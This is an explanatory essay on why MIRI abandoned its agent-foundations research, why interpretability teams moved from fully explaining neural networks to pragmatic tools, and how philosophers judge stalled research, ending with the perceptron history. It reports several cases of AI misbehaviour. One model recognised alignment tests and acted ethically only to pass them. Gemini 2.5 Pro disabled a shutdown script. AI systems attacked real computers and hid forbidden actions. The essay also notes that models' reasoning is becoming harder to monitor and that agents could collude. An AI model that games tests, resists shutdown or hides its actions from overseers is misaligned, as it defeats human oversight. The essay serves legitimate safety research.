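MIRI assessed its newer research in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Malo Bourgon, then the chief operating officer, wrote the update, but it was Soares, speaking for himself and Yudkowsky in one passage, who said that the attempt to find practical new foundations for AI without gradient descent had "largely failed". He meant that neither of them had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus.

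Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Whatever the cause, he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive, and that it was better to move to projects with a real chance of influencing the first such systems. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

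MIRI used the word "failed" for research that it judged to have stalled and to deserve lower priority than other work. Soares still had some hope in the theory. Some of his colleagues kept trying to rescue the projects, while others left or tried something else. Lack of money does not seem to have been the cause, since MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

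The verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI highlighted two pieces of published theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

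### A verdict that outsiders cannot check

Whether anyone should try again depends on why the research failed. If MIRI carried out good ideas badly, another team could succeed with them. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat the attempt. If the problem was very hard, more people or more time might help. If the deadline was the reason, the verdict depends on a forecast about AI and could change with it. ARC published its counterexamples to ELK, so any reader could check them for mistakes, but MIRI's statement describes no experiment, theorem or obstacle that would let a reader choose between these explanations.

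MIRI's own researchers may not have had much more evidence. Soares wrote in 2018 that people had to judge the work's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He mentioned one concrete by-product, a solution to the original version of a problem about agents that modify themselves, but the paper was not yet out and he gave no firm date for it.

Five years after the verdict, there was still little public information about it. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, an employee speaking for himself, said that an ambitious research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may not have meant the same project.

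In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed upper and lower limits for a calculation, which makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so an idea like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares did not think anyone could reliably predict which kind of idea MIRI would find.

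He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Explaining half-formed ideas took time and, in his view, helped few people. He acknowledged that secrecy would reduce useful feedback and make it harder to recruit researchers and persuade donors, but he expected it to speed up the research overall.

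Abram Demski, a member of the agent-foundations team, came to the opposite conclusion. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that this lack seemed to slow the research significantly. He also struggled to see how secret work could do any good. People at MIRI had always assumed that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never understood what.

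Neither man had a comparison to support his view, and the failure does not settle the question, because the work might have gone just as slowly in public. But Demski's criticism is hard to dismiss in one respect, since MIRI had made it much less likely that an outsider would spot a basic flaw in the theory, if it had one.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years mostly looking for better plans and writing up its views. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

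He gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast for AGI's arrival was nine years.

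Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and thought technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies was needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

One reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Physicists of the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress came suddenly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The objection is a good reason not to treat MIRI's lack of progress as proof that the problem is hopeless. It is a weaker answer to the argument about deadlines, because a sudden breakthrough could still come too late.

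The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available. It had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separately funded group. A lack of money again seems an unlikely reason, since MIRI (2024) reported that December that it had just over two years of reserves.

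A newsletter reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would give up research that could use the extra time. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. This suggests that the deadline was not the only reason. Another reader asked for a proper postmortem. In 2025, Sabien still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

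### The published mathematics continued

The agent-foundations work was public, so others could continue it. Demski kept working on what he calls tiling, the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. In 2024 the American sister project of ALTER, an Israeli AI safety organisation, hired Appel, a co-author of infra-Bayesianism.

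Some of the later work builds on reflective oracles, another idea from MIRI. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, sometimes answering at random to avoid paradoxes. It helps model situations where two players try to learn each other's strategies, and each has to consider that the other may be a reasoner just like itself, doing the same. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to study how players can learn to act well in games whose rules they don't know, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a predictor can exist that considers universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

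Another line of work concerns programs that can read each other's code. Two such programs play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Each looks for a proof, up to some maximum length k, that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. A proof that both will cooperate would be self-fulfilling, because finding it would make both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch showed that when the proof system can verify this, such a proof must exist for every large enough k, so both programs find it and cooperate. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) carried a belated announcement of his paper just below its summary of the failure.

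*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the result for a specific proof system without assuming the efficiency conditions Critch used. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for without anyone noticing. It presents logical induction and open-source game theory as active research areas with many open problems.

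These results show that there was more mathematics to be done when MIRI let the team go. MIRI may still have been right about its usefulness, because the results are theorems about idealised agents and nobody has used them to align a real system. They also provide no evidence about the private research of 2017 to 2020, which outsiders could not continue.

AI may now speed up this kind of research. When the team left, one reader argued that the field should be ready for a time when AI could help with the work, and AI systems have since proved major theorems. MIRI's estimate of what was achievable in time may therefore prove too pessimistic. But faster proofs help only once researchers know what to prove, and Soares said in 2018 that they were still too confused to state the alignment problem precisely.

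## Why did interpretability teams give up on explaining networks in full?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and their most ambitious aim was to explain a network completely. By December 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned to more modest goals, because full explanation had proved harder than they hoped and a partial understanding of a model could already help with some safety problems. Neither team claimed that a full explanation is impossible. Unlike MIRI, Google DeepMind published the experiments that helped change its mind, so outsiders can judge how well they support the decision.

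### Turning a network back into source code

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as specifying a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, quotes an early statement of this ambition, in which Elhage and colleagues (2021) compared their work to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. They hoped it would explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps reveal the problems of powerful models not yet built. The aim is attractive because a model's deception has to happen somewhere in its calculations, even though its answers may show no sign of it.

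Researchers started with neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. They hoped to find one neuron that responded to cats, another that responded to chairs, and so on. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition. In this theory, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons encodes each concept as a pattern across several neurons, so each neuron takes part in several patterns. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic decided to solve this problem first. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the work as laying a foundation, with the challenge of scaling to large models still to come.

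### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo superposition in another network. It takes the activations at one point in that network and rewrites them as a weighted sum of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of neuron values, and ideally corresponds to one concept. An SAE may have more than 100,000 features, but only a few should be active at once.

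*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest design:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild h from those features. The SAE learns the numbers in W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d, and each column of W_d is the pattern for one feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Training minimises this loss:

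loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. Nobody has to specify which concepts the SAE should find.

Suppose a network has two neurons and the dictionary has three features: cat (1, 0), chair (0, 1) and bread (0.6, 0.8). The activations are (3, 4). Cat at strength 3 plus chair at strength 4 rebuilds them exactly, but so does bread alone at strength 5. If λ is 1, the sparsity penalty is 7 for the first description and 5 for the second, so training favours bread.

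The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present. Lowering bread from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind knew about such flaws. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduced their design, which gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

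It is less clear what would count as success, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check against. Researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. They also checked whether people could understand the features. For this, a language model read passages that activated a feature, described what they had in common, and used the description to predict how the feature would respond to other passages.

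An SAE can do well on this check and still explain very little. In their March 2025 report on "Deprioritising SAE Research", Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues imagined an SAE in which almost all the features represent particular pairs of words, while a small group of unintelligible features does all the reconstruction. The average feature would look excellent because the word-pair features are easy to describe.

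Real SAEs had milder versions of this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams' SAEs found different features in the same model. The sparsity penalty can also cause absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases where both apply. For example, a feature for animals might stay off when the text mentions a dog, because the dog feature already represents the fact that a dog is an animal, and activating both would increase the penalty.

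### A test on harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something that simpler tools did not. They chose the task of recognising when a user is asking a model for something harmful.

They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Here, researchers set the weights using prompts already labelled as harmful or harmless. A probe can draw on every activation, whereas the SAE classifiers used only one or a few features.

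The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples, and a classifier that uses only features for things like danger and violence should be less prone to this.

They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as asking it to play a character. They also made some alarming requests harmless without changing their wording, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless framings absent from the training prompts.

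The team scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training prompts. Classifiers with around 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

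In a second experiment, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Performance dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. One cause, apparently, was that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent that was in the original activations.

The team could not tell how fundamental the problem was. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. If it is, the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly. The SAEs may also have had good features for both the accidental patterns and the real ones. Better training could fix some of these problems but not others.

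The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from a correction to the data made using the SAE. While inspecting the SAE's most useful features, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and some other accidental differences before the final test. Without the SAE, they might not have noticed the problem.

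The team would not have changed its priorities over one disappointing task, but other researchers had also reported poor results when they used SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer their behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers in difficult conditions across many datasets. The SAE classifiers sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The study supports the Google DeepMind report but is not fully independent of it, since two of the five researchers worked on both. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error, which researchers had worked hard to reduce, may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

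Smith and colleagues decided to put fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) aside "for the moment". They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. But they did not tell others to stop. They wrote that fundamental flaws were extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones, and a recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, had already made substantial progress on one flaw, feature absorption.

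### Finding what nobody thought to look for

*Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, argues that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. To detect harmful intent, for example, they can collect examples of it, so a linear probe is the natural tool. But researchers who want to find out what is biasing a model's decisions may have no idea what to label. They can use an SAE to find candidates because it needs no labels.

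There is decent evidence for this. Researchers studying why models make things up found features that seemed to indicate whether the model knew any facts about the person or thing under discussion. Changing the strength of these features could make the model invent answers, or say it did not know the answer to an easy question. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label alone, because the model's behaviour changed as expected from the label. SAEs also helped investigators uncover a goal that their colleagues had secretly trained into a model.

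OpenAI used SAEs in a similar way to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how researchers compared a model before and after such training and used the features whose activity had changed most as a starting point for their investigation.

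But simpler methods can also find surprises. Kantamneni and colleagues spotted accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well without SAEs. In the exercise with the secret goal, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative, although it requires access to that data. The defence is therefore a reason to keep using SAEs, but it offers less support for the original ambition of explaining networks in full, because a method that finds some of a model's unexpected concepts can still miss many others.

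### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe. They called on more researchers who shared their goals to do the same, but did not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop.

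One reason was that the team was disappointed with the work so far, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could make activations understandable. SAEs still reconstructed activations with a significant error that showed no sign of disappearing. Olah had earlier said that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

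Another obstacle was self-repair. Researchers often test what a component does by switching it off, but other components may then compensate, so an important component can appear to do nothing.

Models had also changed. Earlier work could concentrate on how a network chooses its next word, but by late 2025 the behaviour that worried people often involved long written reasoning, many turns of conversation and the use of software tools. To explain such behaviour, researchers have to follow thousands of steps, each with some randomness. But the newer models also gave them more to study, since they showed signs of scheming and of detecting when someone was testing them.

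The team's favourite example came from Anthropic, which ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations while the model ran, misaligned behaviour returned in about 8% of cases. SAE features worked no better than this direction, and discovering that the tests were misleading did not require a full account of the model.

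Google DeepMind wanted researchers to validate every project on a proxy task, a measurable problem in current models that stands in for one expected in future models. It also wanted them to try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the network. The team had done this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish its assigned maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

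Proxy tasks have their own weaknesses. A lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", then miss every lie from a model that plans more carefully. The Sonnet work also began as open-ended exploration rather than with a proxy task. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if the model thought it was talking to real users, and found objective tasks useful mainly for checking an idea at the end. Google DeepMind acknowledged this, but thought few other researchers had such good judgement or such early access to new models.

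### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. Its interpretability team had long focused on breaking models into understandable components and working out how these combine to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gave more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He said a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

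Much of his case for changing course was that the new work had become urgent. Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which works only if the important thinking appears there. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

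Lindsey also reported that translating internal activity into ordinary text was proving tractable. Anthropic had introduced one method in May. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the second learns to turn that description back into activations. Training rewards them when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals.

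This is the same basic idea as an SAE, but with a passage of text in the middle instead of a short list of features. Its great advantage is that people can read the result directly. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents using the tool also beat other methods on a benchmark that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing its training data.

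The descriptions fall short of the explanations that Elhage and colleagues had in mind. A description might reveal that a model is treating a prompt as a possible test, but not how the network computed this or how it will affect the model's behavior. Training also doesn't directly reward accuracy. Two copies of a model could in principle learn to use wording that lets the second rebuild the activations but misleads a human reader, much as a reporter in the ELK contest could have passed on information in code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

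Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey warned that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The case for carrying on

Many people still pursue the ambitious programme. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in Arb Research's survey, estimates their number at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for the programme in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

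Gao compared partial methods to debugging with print statements, which each give the programmer a little information and can easily lead to the wrong picture. A debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose several false assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because AGI will probably look very different from current models.

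He pointed to progress on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left out a whole class of other components. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values and confirmed that the model still showed the behaviour.

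The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because the team trained special models with few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledged this but expected that the techniques could be extended to existing models. He did not expect this approach to handle the largest models by itself. He hoped it could produce a fully understandable version of GPT-1, the 2018 model that began OpenAI's GPT series, and that researchers could apply what they learned to its successors.

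One reader objected that no person could keep all the detail of a modern AI system in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts would not solve this, because someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere changed the answer. ARC's search for mechanistic explanations avoids the first problem because it does not require people to understand the explanations. The reader added that if Gao wanted only a much better approximation, it was unclear how his programme differed from the pragmatic one.

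Another reader replied that partial tools are inherently limited, because a model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the signal instead of dropping the behaviour. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause and also be harder to evade. This reader thought ambitious work could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of help from AI, even if its results looked very limited at the time.

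In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misjudged from the start how hard networks are to explain. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In his view, most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and gradually came to detect others related to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary.

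In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He did not yet understand the other 2–4%. If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly and never needed SAEs to untangle them.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so some people outside the field greeted the new figure as a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considered the new work important but pointed out that the two percentages are not directly comparable. Cammarata says the number depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what someone regards as one job.

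Knowing what each neuron responds to would also be only part of a full explanation, because a network's behaviour comes from the way its neurons combine. testingthewaters recalls that one reason for interpretability was to explain unexpected behaviour in situations outside the training data. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text well but fail in those situations.

### Were the tests fair?

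Both teams mainly deprioritised explaining networks in full. They kept studying the insides of models with many of the same tools, and Google DeepMind described ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Google DeepMind also considered progress too slow, so it was partly judging that the work had stalled. Anthropic's reasons had more to do with its urgent need for help with current models.

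The harmful-intent test was a fair way to decide whether developers should use SAEs to detect harmful prompts, but a less fair test of whether SAEs can help explain a network. A speedometer is better than a complete wiring diagram for finding out how fast a car is going, but it doesn't show how the engine works. Even if linear probes beat SAEs at every detection task, that would not show that the SAEs' features were wrong.

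The experiment on reconstructed activations is more relevant to the original aim. A complete account of a model cannot leave out information the model has, and the SAEs left out some that mattered. But SAEs are only one proposed route to a full explanation. Their failure would be weak evidence against other routes, such as training models with fewer connections or, if Cammarata is right, studying the neurons as they are.

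Google DeepMind thinks ambitious work should be judged on practical tasks, like everything else. This makes sense for a team choosing what to do before AGI arrives, especially one that takes seriously the chance of that happening within two to five years. But it is a harsh standard for research whose main benefits would come only once the explanation was nearly complete. Gao's preferred measures are closer to the original aim, since they test whether an explanation can replace the part of the network it describes without making the model worse. By his own account, the strictest of these give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Those scores confirm that a full explanation was still a long way off, but they can't show whether anyone is getting closer.

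## How can a stalled agenda be told from an unfinished one?

Philosophers of science have proposed several standards for telling a stalled agenda from an unfinished one, but none is reliable while the work is still going on. In the perceptron controversy of the 1960s, for example, two critics of early neural networks proved that a simple kind of network could not do certain tasks, and guessed that research on more complicated networks would lead nowhere. The proof still holds, but the guess was wrong, since today's leading AI systems are networks of that more complicated kind.

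### New predictions or patches

Karl Popper had argued that scientists should reject a theory once observation refutes it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a standard that fitted how good scientists behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought Popper's rule would condemn some of the best science. For example, if the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus claimed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. The shift is so small that nobody detected it until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted the theory.

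Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme is a series of theories with a shared hard core, which researchers protect from refutation by changing the assumptions around it. When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for example, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body that might be pulling on the planet. In a progressive programme, such changes lead to surprising predictions, some of which come true. Lakatos's examples include Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. In a degenerating programme, the changes predict nothing new, or the predictions fail and researchers explain the failures away.

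Alignment researchers mostly want to build things that work, but they can use a similar test by checking whether a fix also works on cases it wasn't designed for. Suppose a lie detector for AI models misses lies told in French. If its designers add French examples to the training data, they have patched one failure. If they find that the detector was relying on English phrasing, change what it measures, and discover that it now also catches lies in Japanese, they have learned something more general.

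The test can mislead even the people who invented it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. After James Flynn showed in 1987 that people scored much higher than their parents' and grandparents' generations, which heredity could not explain, the environmental programme took the lead.

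### When should anyone stop?

Paul Feyerabend posed a dilemma for Lakatos. If funders must cut off every degenerating programme, they will sometimes end one that would have recovered. If they may keep funding such programmes, with no time limit on recovery, the standard never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising researchers, who could stay with a degenerating one as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them, and describes the dilemma as unsolved.

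A time limit would help only if someone knew how long it should be. Thirteen years was enough to reverse Urbach's verdict, but the shift in the stars took almost three centuries to detect. The expected arrival of powerful AI gives alignment researchers a deadline of sorts, which can be a good reason to change projects but isn't evidence that the abandoned idea was wrong.

Larry Laudan separated the decision to accept a theory from the decision to work on it. *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on how to judge which ideas deserve further work, credits him as one of the first philosophers to do so. According to von Eckardt's summary in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan's rule is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is making faster progress at solving problems than any of its rivals.

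Suppose an established method solves 40 of 50 test problems, only one more than it did three years ago. A new method solves ten, up from two a year ago. An engineer who needs answers today should use the established method, but a researcher could reasonably work on the new one.

Laudan's rule gives a reason to join the fastest-moving agenda, but it does not imply that everyone else should leave theirs. An agenda's speed also depends partly on how many people work on it. If funders abandon an agenda, its progress will slow, and the slowdown will then seem to justify their decision.

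### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns from examples. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes its public debut in July 1958, when a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

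The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a mistake, a simple rule adjusts the weights. The rule is guaranteed to find weights that do the task if any exist. The open question was which tasks have such weights.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT answered it for many tasks in their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*. The best-known example is exclusive-or, or XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four possible inputs then impose these conditions:

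- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a is greater than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b is greater than t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b is at most t.

Since a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b is greater than t. But a + b must also be no greater than t. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so more training cannot help.

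Minsky and Papert's general results covered a more capable machine, with fixed detectors between the image and the adjustable weights. XOR is the two-point case of parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of points is lit. A detector connected to both points makes XOR easy, but they proved that parity on a larger image requires at least one detector connected to every point. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would have to be connected to many hundreds of points. Detectors that large defeated the purpose of a machine meant to combine small pieces of local evidence. An ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily.

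### What they only guessed

Researchers already knew a way round the XOR problem, which was to add a hidden unit between the inputs and the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give a network of this kind. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and turns on if the total exceeds 0.5:

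| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

But someone had chosen these weights by hand. Nobody in the 1960s had a good method for training hidden units, because training examples specify the correct output but not what a hidden unit should do.

Minsky and Papert had no proof that such a method was impossible. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension [to networks with several layers] is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They thought someone might find a powerful learning theorem, or a deep reason why there wasn't one.

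Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a starting point for the final design. Perceptron researchers had studied the simplest machine first but were more interested in networks with several layers. He also pointed out that people are bad at parity too, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. But Block had only promising early work on the larger networks, and no reliable way to train them.

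### How backpropagation reversed the guess

Rumelhart and colleagues presented the missing method, backpropagation, in 1985, and others worked on similar ideas at about the same time. Backpropagation calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. It needs units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, because with a unit that switches abruptly, it can't determine whether a small change in the unit's weights would help.

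The network first calculates its output o, which training compares with the target t. The output unit's error signal is:

δ = (t − o) × o × (1 − o)

A hidden unit with output h, connected to the output unit by weight w, then gets the signal:

δ_h = h × (1 − h) × w × δ

With several output units, we add the products w × δ. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads into and the output of the unit it comes from.

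Suppose the target is 1, the output is 0.6, and a hidden unit with output 0.5 has a weight of −2. The output unit's signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. The hidden unit's signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) × 0.096 = −0.048. The negative sign means that the hidden unit was lowering the output, so training makes it less active on this example.

In one run, a network learned XOR after 558 passes through the four examples. Rumelhart and colleagues repeated the experiment hundreds of times, and the network got stuck only twice. They also trained networks on parity problems with up to eight inputs. In a typical solution, the hidden units together counted the active inputs.

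All of this is consistent with the 1969 proof. Networks without hidden units still cannot learn XOR, and the hidden units in the parity networks received connections from every input, as the theorem requires. But the new method lacked the kind of guarantee Minsky and Papert had been looking for. Training could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, and Rumelhart and colleagues had only experimental evidence that this was rare on the problems they tried.

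In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert noted that the network had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn XOR (558 passes through four examples), and asked whether people should be more struck that it learned or that it learned so slowly. He considered the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated". Believers could read the result as a first step and sceptics as a sign of weakness, and only later work could settle who was right.

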